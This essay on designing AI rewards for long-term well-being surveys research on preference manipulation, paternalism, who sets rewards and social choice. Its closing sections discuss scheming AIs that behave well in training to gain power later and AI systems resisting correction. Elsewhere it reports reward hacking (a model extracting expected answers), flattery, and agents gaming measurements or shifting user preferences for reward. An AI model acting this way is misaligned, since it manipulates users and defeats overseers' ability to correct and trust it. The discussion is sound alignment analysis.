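Two 2026 papers call for rewards that take account of longer-term well-being. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) compare the immediate benefits of AI with its possible long-term harm to people's thinking, relationships, emotions, and sense of identity and control. For example, AI advice before a difficult conversation may give someone confidence, but regularly relying on such advice may weaken their ability to settle disagreements. They also describe a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. They don't claim that training on short-term ratings is the only cause of such effects.

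Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI providers offer at least one optional mode whose goal is the user's long-term well-being. In this mode, the user could choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with her or challenges her. Their example is someone who repeatedly asks for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once. After several weeks of such answers, the user may have avoided facing the situation, but a rater who saw only one answer would not notice.

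Anderson and colleagues want to ask users again days or weeks later about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. For larger studies, they suggest established questionnaires. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate how far they agree with five statements about their life as a whole. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

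They describe three kinds of training signal that could come from such work:

- A judge could score each answer for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's point of view. This is the cheapest signal, but somebody has to check that it predicts later outcomes.
- A value model could predict how a conversation will turn out from its first part, and the developer could reward changes in that prediction.
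- Developers could compare whole conversations by their outcomes, and prefer those that led to less regret. This is the most expensive because people have to report the outcomes later.

The questionnaires are much better suited to comparing large groups than to scoring one conversation. If a new assistant raised life satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations, a trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People also get used to changes in their lives, as Anderson and colleagues point out, so satisfaction may return to its old level even after advice that improved someone's circumstances. Denton and colleagues add that researchers struggle to attribute a change to a particular model behaviour, because so much else happens in a person's life.

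Later measurements might not show a benefit from today's assistants. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their well-being did not improve.

### Conversations that weaken a user's judgement

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* gives an idea of how often conversations could cause this kind of harm. The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them. They looked for signs that a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, adopt value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief that she is under surveillance, declare her partner "toxic", or write every message she sends him.

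Of the three, severe potential was most common for false beliefs, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

In the study, losing a skill counts as harmful only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on her values. By this standard, someone who can use satellite navigation isn't harmed by forgetting how to find her way by the stars, but she may be harmed if she can no longer decide how to answer a friend without asking Claude.

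The above-average thumbs-up ratings for such conversations came from a separate sample of more than 500,000, which the researchers also searched for signs that the harm had happened. Users who had acted against their values gave ratings well below average, often because they already regretted it. Some wrote "It wasn't me" about messages that Claude had drafted. But users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, and most of them went on believing it.

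A later rating would therefore detect only some of the harm. Someone who regrets sending a message can say so a week later. But someone who has come to believe that her colleagues are conspiring against her may be even more grateful to the assistant after a year than she was on the first day.

To test whether Anthropic's reward model would encourage harmful answers, the researchers wrote 360 prompts meant to provoke them, generated 32 answers to each and picked the one with the highest score. This selection did not change the share of harmful answers much. The reward model therefore favored them less than the users' ratings suggest, but it did not protect against them either.

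These figures are rough. The researchers saw only single conversations, not what people did afterwards, and they couldn't observe anyone's real values. They also don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer.

### When the system can change the judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem in mathematical form. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores every event. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state θ (theta), which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a now affects two things:

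next situation and next cognitive state ~ P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

reward for the same event = R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the current situation and s′ is the next one. Because the reward function depends on θ, a person can judge an event good before θ changes and bad afterwards, so somebody has to decide which θ to use.

In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories and would score each showing −100. After one showing, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who scores each further showing +100. Suppose doing nothing is always worth 0 and the system acts three times.

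| Whose judgement counts | Showing the material three times | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start, for all three steps | −300 | Do nothing |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Show it |
| Bob at the end, for all three steps | +300 | Show it |

Using Bob's initial preferences to set the reward works only because he starts out as someone most people would trust. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that served those preferences would keep showing him conspiracy material and, if he later lost interest, would try to draw him back to it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

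An earlier self can also ask for a life that the later self hates. Derek wants to become a poet, but once he is one, he dislikes it. A system that serves his earlier self will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he rates every day of it at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. These are the main candidates for the judge, applied to a tutor:

| Judge | What the tutor may do | What is ruled out or lost |
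|---|---|---|
| The pupil before tutoring | Hold her to the aims she had at seven | Serving aims she acquires later |
| The pupil at each moment | Change her so that she is easier to please, if this pays off overall | Lessons whose benefits she never comes to value |
| The pupil after tutoring | Make any change that she ends up approving | Only changes that she still rejects afterwards |
| The pupil as she would have become without the tutor | Serve interests that she would have developed anyway | Credit for new interests that only the tutor could have awakened |
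| An idealised pupil, for example one with full information | Whatever the designer thinks she would approve | Whatever the designer thinks she would reject |
| Every pupil she could become | Only what all of them find at least as good as no tutoring | Almost everything, if they disagree |

Consulting every possible self is the only one of the eight rules that guarantees no self is worse off than without the system. But if the seven-year-old would rather have no tutor than do homework, this rule would forbid homework, even if every older version of her would be grateful. In Bob's case, the rule requires the system to do nothing. Consulting an idealised self can allow the system to do more, but somebody has to decide what an ideal pupil would want, and this may be no easier than choosing the reward directly.

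A developer could also give the earlier and later selves a share each. With a weight of w on Bob at the start and 1 − w on the conspiracy theorist, each showing is worth

−100w + 100(1 − w) = 100(1 − 2w)

This is positive if w is below one half and negative if w is above it. The decision therefore depends entirely on w, which Bob's preferences don't determine.

Training over longer periods can make this worse. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple case in which the system can change a person's preferences once, permanently. They prove that a system rewarded by the person's judgement at each moment will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the best average reward after the change, judged by the new preferences, is clearly higher than the best average without it.

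A long training period can give a system reason to change people, because the loss from changing someone is temporary and the gain continues. If making a pupil easier to please loses the system 500 points of satisfaction at first and then adds one point a day, the system is down 135 points after a year but up 3,150 after ten. A developer who extends the training period to ten years for the pupil's good therefore also gives the system a reason to change her. If the period is short, the system ignores delayed harms, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes.

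Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows how people's preferences change, and they use deliberately simple examples. These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The researchers are still cautiously hopeful, because people help friends and children in acceptable ways without a theory of which of a person's changing selves to serve.

### Transformative experience and aspiration

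In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul explains why the earlier self may be a poor judge even without manipulation. She imagines a chance to become a vampire. People who have done it say they love it and would never go back, but nobody can know beforehand what it is like, and the change also alters what a person cares about. Paul argues that having a first child can be like this. Someone who tries to choose by imagining how good each life would be for her lacks the information she needs.

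A preference stated before such a change is partly a guess, and approval given afterward may be one of the change's effects, like Bob's ratings. If an AI mentor persuades a student to give up medicine for music, neither her answer at 18 nor her answer at 30 settles whether the advice was good. Even a perfect forecast of both answers wouldn't settle it.

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who help bring about such a change in themselves. A student may take a course on classical music before she enjoys the music. She wants to come to value it, but has only a rough idea of what that value is. Her reason for listening is provisional because she expects to understand that reason better later. Callard calls this process aspiration when the person works towards the new value rather than drifting into it.

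This offers a way to distinguish the music student, who was trying to change, from Bob, who wasn't. Their later preferences alone aren't enough to distinguish them. A tutor's reward could depend both on whether the pupil has an interest at the end and on whether she set out to acquire it and did much of the work herself. The developer would need a record of her aims from the start, and even then an AI system could suggest an aim and help her pursue it. Young children also have few aims of this kind, so adults have to choose some of their lessons before the children can see the point.

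### Paternalism

If a developer rewards a system for what is good for users later instead of what they ask for now, critics can object that the developer is imposing its own idea of a good life. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that ideas of well-being differ between people and cultures, and they don't want one fixed definition to replace users' immediate preferences. The Anthropic researchers go further and argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant that substitutes its own judgement for the user's can disempower her even if it means well.

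Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose the well-being mode and be able to leave it. If the assistant disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why, citing evidence or the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. They admit that some paternalism remains, since the default setting and the names of the modes also influence people.

This is a good answer for an adult who wants blunt career advice, but it still requires choosing between a person's earlier and later wishes. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later orders it to get her fast food. If she can always overrule the assistant, her earlier request has no force, but if she can't, a company's product is refusing to get an adult the food she asked for. A waiting period, such as an hour, would be a compromise, but somebody still has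 to choose its length.

A system can still influence people when its developer leaves their long-term interests out of the reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that most systems that interact with people will affect their preferences, whether or not anyone intends it. Even an assistant that always complies affects what its users come to expect from other people. The objection to paternalism is therefore a strong reason to let people see and refuse the objective, but a weaker reason to train on immediate approval.

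### AI as a temptation for junior researchers

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows how an extra option can hurt people even when they are free to ignore it, if resisting temptation takes effort. Replies that rely on users' choice often assume that this can't happen.

In their economic model, a junior researcher can do a short project that pays off now or a long one that pays more later. She can work alone or have AI do the project. AI makes success more likely while she is unskilled, but she acquires skill only by working alone. Her payoff in each period is

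u = r − α(τ − r)² + δr′

Here r is the expected payoff now, r′ the expected payoff next period and δ the discount factor. The best immediate payoff available to her is τ, and α measures how hard she finds it to resist. The squared term is the cost of self-control, which she incurs whenever she passes up the best immediate payoff, even if she could get that payoff only by using AI.

Suppose she succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI. Success is worth 1 in a short project and 2 in a long one, after discounting, and α is 1.5.

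| | Short project alone | Long project alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 0.40 | 0.40 × 2 − 1.5 × 0.40² = 0.56 |
| AI available but not used | 0.40 − 1.5 × 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.40 × 2 − 1.5 × 0.80² = −0.16 |

Without AI, the researcher prefers the long project. Once AI is available, a patient researcher still works alone because she wants the skill, but she switches to the short project, even though she never uses AI. With these numbers, a less patient researcher (a discount factor below about 0.76) has AI do the short project, which is worth 0.80 to her now, and doesn't learn. When the temptation is weaker, some researchers have AI do the long project, and they don't learn either.

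In the model, AI can also lead researchers to acquire more skill. Suppose success in a long project is worth 5 and α is also 5. An unskilled researcher without AI does long projects worth 0.40 × 5 − 5 × 0.40² = 1.2 per period. If she became skilled, she would always succeed, so she would always be tempted by the sure payoff of 1 from a short project. A long project would then be worth 5 − 5 × 1² = 0, and she would do short projects instead. Since these are worth only 1, she is better off unskilled and doesn't learn.

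When AI arrives, staying unskilled becomes less attractive to the researcher because she now has to resist the payoff that AI offers. If she stays unskilled, she can get at most 0.8 per period, so if she is patient enough, she acquires the skill and gets 1, down from 1.2 before AI. In this example she also gives up long projects altogether, so a rise in skill doesn't mean more long-term research.

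Fudenberg and Levine's results are theoretical and depend on how they model self-control. If the cost of self-control rose linearly instead of quadratically, unused AI could no longer reverse the choice between the two projects. Fudenberg and Levine also assume that skilled researchers succeed more often without AI than with it, which fits badly with laboratories where experienced staff use AI heavily. They acknowledge that AI could strengthen the incentive to learn if it makes experts much more productive. Their model leaves out tools like GPT Tutor that help people learn.

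Other evidence supports the more ordinary worry that people who delegate work don't learn from it. Fudenberg and Levine cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI assistance reduced software engineers' understanding and skills without making them significantly faster. The reduction was largest among engineers who fully delegated their tasks.

Fudenberg and Levine suggest training rules and staged access, so that people learn a skill before they can use AI for it. A laboratory might give new staff AI tools only after they have spent a year running their own experiments. In the second example, this rule would remove the temptation and restore the researcher's payoff of 1.2 while it lasted, but she would again remain unskilled. The laboratory would have to decide whether it wanted her to be more skilled or better off by her own standards.

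## Who sets the reward: developers, users, experts or the public

A company that sets the reward for an AI model decides for everyone who uses the model and for many people who never will, whereas a laboratory that makes new staff work for a year without AI tools decides only for a handful of people, who can object or leave. Few of the people affected by the reward could say who set it, because the decision is made in several steps. Employees describe how the model should behave, other people and other models turn the description into tasks and scores, and somebody finally judges the result good enough to release.

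### From a written document to a score

Anthropic calls its description of intended behaviour a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. According to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic employee Amanda Askell wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who doubted that training could wait a year to measure profits, wrote significant parts of it. *Claude's Constitution* also lists "several Claude models" as authors and thanks external reviewers. More people work on the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any OpenAI employee can comment on it or propose changes, and dozens have written parts of it. Staff from several departments approve the final version.

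Neither document produces a score by itself. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training data and to rank the model's responses. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the basic method. A language model reads a principle and two answers, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. Those picks train a reward model, just as human comparisons do. If the principle is to choose the answer that leaves a pupil more capable, the grading model has to guess that long-term effect from two short texts in each comparison.

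For many tasks, developers also need scoring rubrics, which experts or language models write. OpenAI says its Model Spec is not a complete account of its training, so the public can't see how much any sentence in it counts. A company could devote a chapter of such a document to people's independence and still give it one point out of twenty in the rubrics.

Human raters add their own judgement. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The team said it was aligning the model to several groups, including the contractors, the researchers who wrote their instructions, and the customers whose requests made up much of the data. The team did not claim that these were the right people. Since then, ordinary users have also given feedback through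 thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, usually without knowing how much their votes count.

The company decides whether to release a model. In April 2025, OpenAI weighed a few testers' unease against good ratings and released a flattering version of GPT-4o.

Businesses and users can direct a trained model, but their instructions do not change the reward. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work. Anthropic's models have a similar order of trust, with Anthropic first, then the businesses that build on its models, then users. A tutoring company can therefore tell the model to give hints, and a pupil can ask for harder exercises. These instructions select from behaviour that earlier training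 has already made more or less likely.

### What the companies promise about the long term

Anthropic wants Claude to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". It accepts reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if she has said that she wants to improve, she might not endorse relying on Claude to write it. Anthropic doesn't want to impose its own idea of a good life, so it refers Claude to what people have long thought about being a good presence in someone's life. Most cultures regard flattery and manipulation as harmful, and support for a person's growth as a sign of care.

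This guidance is sensible for many conversations, but it doesn't determine how many exam points a pupil should give up for more independence. The phrase "on reflection" also means that somebody else again has to imagine what an idealised pupil would think.

OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". In December 2025, according to Mint's *New OpenAI model spec puts teen protection ahead of helpfulness*, it put the safety of users aged 13 to 17 above all other objectives and told ChatGPT to encourage teenagers to rely on trusted adults and offline relationships. The latest version of its Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the company's guidance around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's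 ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

A developer could turn "human agency" into a reward in many ways, and some of them would conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A lesson that helps a pupil now but harms her later is a difficult case. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the update. The company usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects to achieve within about three months. That schedule is reasonable for revising a product, but the results of a child's education won't be known in time for the next revision.

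### Four tests for a reward setter

The table compares the candidates by what they know, what they can lose, whether the people affected accept their authority, and whether anyone could still hold them to account after ten years.

| Reward setter | Knowledge | Stake | Accepted authority | Answerable in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | How training works; little about a particular pupil or field | Sales, reputation, lawsuits | Customers accept their terms; others have agreed to nothing | Perhaps the company, rarely the same staff |
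| Users | Their own aims and circumstances | Their own time, health and careers | Strong over their own lives | They live with the result but answer to nobody |
| Expert communities | Causes and past failures in their field | Professional standing, funding | Stronger on facts than on values | Often, through journals and professional bodies |
| The public | What different people want and fear | Costs they bear as citizens | Potentially the widest | Only if an institution keeps asking |
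| AI systems | Broad reading, no life with the consequences | Nothing comparable | Only what people lend them | Usually replaced long before |

Developers know the training method best. Only they can see how a change to the reward affects the model, and they can correct an obvious mistake within days. Anthropic also accepts in writing that it is "ultimately responsible for Claude".

Users and the public have less authority than developers. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values late in 2025, and that Askell confirmed Anthropic had used it in training. Anthropic published the full text only in January 2026, so for a while customers were using a model whose governing document they couldn't read. Publication let outsiders criticise the text but gave them no power to change it. Mowshowitz points out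 in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic doesn't say who must approve amendments.

OpenAI has become more careful about claiming moral authority. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed benefiting humanity among the objectives for model behaviour. By March 2026, the company described this as its own goal, not one that models should pursue by themselves. It argued that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. Having models follow users' instructions avoids some of this judgment. But a model can follow the instruction "teach me history" in thousands of ways, and the reward still influences which one it chooses.

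### Users and the era of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton would give users a larger part in setting the reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they criticise training on human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before seeing its results. A system that learns from such ratings can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from measurements of the world. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward might combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps, and if she wants to learn Spanish, it might be her exam results.

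The proposal works on two levels, which can be written as

r = f(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ; w)

Here m₁ to mₙ are the measurements, and w is the settings of a neural network that sets how much each one counts for this user's goal. The system acts to increase r. The user occasionally reports how satisfied she is, and training adjusts w so that r better predicts her satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning.

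Rewarding a chatbot for a pupil's Spanish exam results has an advantage over using thumbs ratings, because the chatbot can't improve the results just by praising her. Users also know things about their own aims that no company does. But if the pupil wants to live in Madrid, her exam results are still a surrogate for being able to do so. Her satisfaction report can correct the reward, but if she gives it before she goes, it is another foresight rating, made before the outcome is known. A user also has authority only over her own life. A landlord who asks an agent to raise rental income can supply excellent measurements, but his tenants will bear much of the result.

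Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the proposal fails for a more basic reason. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that a penalty for lying is the same reward as a penalty for getting caught lying, although only the first sounds like a good idea, because the system loses points only when somebody detects the lie. Measurements have the same problem. A fitness agent that can write to the user's health records could increase her recorded steps without getting her to walk more. An agent that can influence her satisfaction could also loosen the check on the measurements.

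Byrnes expects that a powerful reinforcement learning agent with the wrong reward would be indifferent to whether people live or die. He calls Silver and Sutton's analysis "cursory and flawed", though he credits them with having a proposal at all, unlike most researchers in the field.

As a partial answer, Silver and Sutton say that people could change the reward when they notice signs of harm, much as they adjust one another's goals when somebody games those goals. They also expect experiments in the physical world to slow a system down, which would leave time for corrections. This seems adequate when the harm is visible and the system can't prevent the correction. But a system that plans far ahead may have a reason to prevent it, because a new reward would change what the system pursues. And when an outcome takes ten years, the signs of harm may come too late to help much.

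Byrnes is writing about future agents that learn mostly by reinforcement, which he considers much harder to align than today's language models. So his forecast doesn't show that a Spanish tutor would act against its user. But his point about detected and undetected lies doesn't depend on the agent being superhuman. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted expected answers shows that current models also exploit a measurement when they can.

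### Expert communities

A profession can remember its mistakes for longer than an AI model stays in use. About 30 years after the CAST heart-drug trial, cardiologists still included its lesson in a guideline. If a medical association wrote the rubric for an AI adviser, the association would probably still exist when the results came in. Its members could lose their standing, and in some professions their licence, for bad advice.

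The same trial also shows that a plausible theory can mislead experts who lack outcome data, as it did the cardiologists. Experts can also share an interest that biases their judgment. Scientists who rated AI hypotheses preferred those that resembled their own, and a national association of maths teachers may not be the best judge of how much time children should spend on music.

When setting a reward, it makes sense to rely on experts to predict outcomes and on the people affected to say how much those outcomes matter. People generally accept an engineer's judgment on whether a bridge will stand, but they have less reason to accept her view on whether the town needs a bridge or a clinic. Similarly, cardiologists could estimate how much a treatment lengthens life and how often it causes fatigue, while patients say how much fatigue an extra year is worth. A rubric that gives a single score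 for "good medical advice" makes this division impossible. At present the company also picks the experts and can ignore them, so their reputation may give the reward more credibility than their actual influence justifies.

### Two experiments with public input

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people write short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

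The researchers didn't simply take the most popular statements. Polis divides participants into groups that vote alike, and a statement's score is roughly the product of its support in each group:

score = (share who agree in group 1) × (share who agree in group 2)

Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one agree with a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement with 70% support in both groups scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and ranks higher. The rule protects minorities but tends to leave out questions that divide people, and how much weight to give exam results relative to independence may well be such a question.

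The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. It emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. The researchers used the same method to train two small models, one on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language understanding and maths, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. In March 2024, Anthropic announced that Claude 3's constitution included one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

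Public input can change a model without making it less capable. The researchers still had to choose the participants, write the starting statements, remove duplicates and turn votes into training data. The tests measured the models' immediate answers, so they can't show whether people would have been better off after years of using one model or the other.

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reports that it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave. Participants compared possible answers to questions on which people's values differ, and OpenAI checked whether their preferences matched its Model Spec. Most did, and OpenAI changed parts of the Spec to address some of the disagreements. The edits did not by themselves change any model, and OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

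A survey of a thousand people can estimate one country's opinion to within about 3 percentage points. If the thousand are split equally among 20 countries, each country has 50 participants and a margin of error of about 14 points. A larger sample would reduce that margin, but it wouldn't make it possible to know what a ten-year outcome will be. Surveys are best suited to questions of value, such as whether a spending adviser should put the sickest district first, but people who answer those questions in ten minutes may change their minds once they hear the arguments.

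### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Even a perfect survey leaves the problem of combining the answers. Suppose three citizens rank what an AI tutor should put first.

| Citizen | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Exams | Independence | Well-being |
| Ben | Independence | Well-being | Exams |
| Chloe | Well-being | Exams | Independence |

Two of the three citizens prefer exams to independence, two prefer independence to well-being, and two prefer well-being to exams. Each citizen's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner.

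In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is more than a defect of majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

- The rule produces a consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order those two.
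- No one person's ranking always settles the group's.

Ordinary reward models approximate the Borda count, which breaks the condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people compare those two. An unwanted third research proposal could therefore change which of the other two ranks higher.

The theorem rules out a perfect rule of this kind, but not a reasonable one. It covers only rules based on rankings, so it doesn't apply to a rule that also uses how strongly people feel, though people may exaggerate their feelings. The theorem also assumes that people could hold any ranking, and on some questions they don't. For example, if five citizens must agree on a weight for independence, and each likes a weight less the further it is from her favourite, majority voting has a clear winner. With favourites of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the median of 0.4 beats any other weight.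 The citizen who wants 0.9 gains nothing by asking for 1.0, since the median stays the same, whereas an average would rise from 0.48 to 0.50. When citizens vote on two or more weights together, there is generally no clear winner.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use social choice theory when they decide whom to ask, in what form and how to combine the answers. That is good advice, since training already uses a voting rule that nobody chose on its merits. The theory can show which kinds of unfairness each rule permits, but it doesn't settle who may vote or which kind matters least. It also can't take account of the people affected when they are unable to answer, because it needs their answers to combine.

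### People nobody can ask

Suppose an AI adviser is assessing a drainage scheme that would cost each of a town's 1,000 residents $50 and later save each of 3,000 future residents $100. The total saving is six times the cost. If the current residents vote according to their own costs, they will all reject the scheme, and a reward model trained on their votes would give it a low score.

Some institutions give future people a representative. A 2015 Welsh law created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but can't overrule them. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested a simpler form of representation in *Negotiating with the future* (2017). Small groups decided how to divide money, which affected later groups. When one member was assigned to speak for those later groups, 60% of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of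 groups without such a member. An AI company could ask some of its raters to speak for future people in the same way.

Representatives can speak for future people best on needs that are easy to predict, such as dry houses. A representative in 2026 can only guess what people will think of AI companions in 2076, and those opinions will partly depend on the systems that people build now. The problem is milder with children. Adults have to answer for a seven-year-old, but someone can plan to ask her in ten years whether she agrees with them.

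### AI systems that write and apply rewards

AI systems already help set the reward at nearly every step. Claude models contributed to the constitution, language models write rubrics, and judge models apply them millions of times. A commenter on Byrnes's essay observes that a specification becomes a training signal only through another language model's interpretation of it.

Models can also write the reward's code. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions for 29 simulated robot tasks, train a robot with each one, and revise them based on the results. GPT-4's rewards outperformed human experts' rewards on 83% of the tasks. But the researchers had supplied a measure of success for each task, such as how far the robot ran, so GPT-4 only had to find a good way to teach a goal that people had already set. A ten-year research project would have no such measure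 to test the rewards against.

There are good reasons to give AI this work. Human raters are slow, tire easily and can't read a 200-page research log for every training update. A model can apply the same published principle to every case, and auditors can rerun the model to check its judgments. The HealthBench results also suggest that a model can grade medical answers well.

The main objection is that models can share errors. If three people each misjudge 20% of cases independently, their majority is wrong in only about 10%. If three copies of a model all misjudge the same 20%, their majority is still wrong in 20%, however often the developer asks them. The gap between language models and researchers in the *TIGER* study could be an error of this kind. If similar models write the rubric, grade the answers and test the finished product, a preference they share may never show up as an error.

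Training can also pass such a preference on to the next model. Anthropic warns that any version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and that people need to be able to find and correct them. This is harder if the model with the mistaken views helped write the standard. OpenAI says that greater intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make. If a company gave a very capable model only the rule "be helpful and safe", the model would decide every disputed case, and people would have no written guidance on those cases to debate.

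Mowshowitz would like Anthropic to promise to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change to the constitution, and to say publicly when it overrides either of them. This would create a useful record, and a model might spot contradictions that people missed. But the model's approval would be weak evidence that the values were right, because training on the constitution teaches a model to approve of it. It seems safer to let models draft and apply rewards where people regularly check samples against independent judgements, and to leave the choice of values to people who can be questioned about it.

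### Firms, competition and whose objectives count

The economist Daron Acemoglu asks "Which humans? Whose objectives?" in a 2026 article for Social Europe. He thinks the leaders of AI companies, whose wealth and political influence have multiplied, have rather different interests from American workers or people in the developing world. A system can do exactly what its developer wants and still serve those people badly. For example, an AI model that replaces junior staff may meet every target its buyer set, even though the staff had no say in those targets.

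Acemoglu also blames recent failures on training models relentlessly to do well on narrow measurements such as user approval, engagement and benchmark scores. He recommends using simpler measurements that are harder to game and limiting each model to one field. A model limited to legal work would have fewer ways to cause trouble in other fields. But simple measurements aren't always hard to game, as clicks and practice scores have shown. His remedy also doesn't answer his own question, because law firms, their clients and the clients' opponents would want different things from a legal model, and somebody would have to choose among them.

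Defenders of the market would answer that nobody has to choose for everyone. One company could sell a tutor that aims at exam results and another a tutor that aims at independence, and parents could pick. Nobody would need to produce a group ranking, so Arrow's theorem wouldn't apply. A company's mistake would affect only its own customers, while a public body's could affect every pupil in the country. Competition also makes companies listen to their customers, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days. These are strong arguments for variety and against having a single committee write one reward for all AI systems.

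The case for letting competition set the reward is weaker when buyers can't judge what they have bought. Economists call a product a credence good if its quality remains hard to judge even after use, as with some medical treatments and car repairs. A parent who buys an AI tutor can see after one term whether marks have gone up, but not whether the child will be able to learn alone at 17. If two companies compete for that parent, the one that raises marks fastest will win customers, including those who care more about independence. The other company may have to copy it or leave the market before its first pupils grow up. Competition also gives no say to people who aren't customers, such as the tenants of a landlord who uses an AI system. And parents can only choose between a tutor rewarded for marks and one rewarded for independence if companies disclose what they reward. Even a published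 constitution discloses this only in part.

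## Ways to keep human judgement over long-term goals

A company that rewarded its AI tutor for what pupils can do at 17 would give parents a good reason to choose it, but a system that learns to bring about results years ahead may also come to pursue long-term goals of its own. It would then have a reason to stop people from correcting it. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to get good long-term results without rewarding AI systems for them directly.

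### Whether distant rewards produce distant goals

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) asks whether an AI system might do well in training in order to gain power later. That strategy makes sense only if the system's goals reach beyond the episode, the period in which the results of its actions can affect its training. If a company scores a month of work by the profit at the end of the month, the episode lasts a month. A system that aims only at that month's profit gains nothing from power it would acquire next year, but one that aims at profit over all time might gain a lot, so it has a reason to behave well until training can no longer change its goal.

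Carlsmith links longer episodes to long-term goals mainly because longer episodes give a system practice in predicting remote consequences and acting on them, though he admits that he is relying partly on a hazy intuition. He also points out that goals may lack a time limit by default. A model given five minutes for a maths problem might still act to have the problem solved after the five minutes are up.

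He also gives reasons for doubt. Training never directly pushes a system to care about anything after the episode, and it penalises the system whenever such concern reduces its reward. If the maths model uses its five minutes to write a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it gets a low score. Developers can also offer a model gold coins now or more gold coins later, and penalise it for choosing later. This stops working once the model understands that it is in training, because a model with distant goals could then take the coins now to avoid being corrected.

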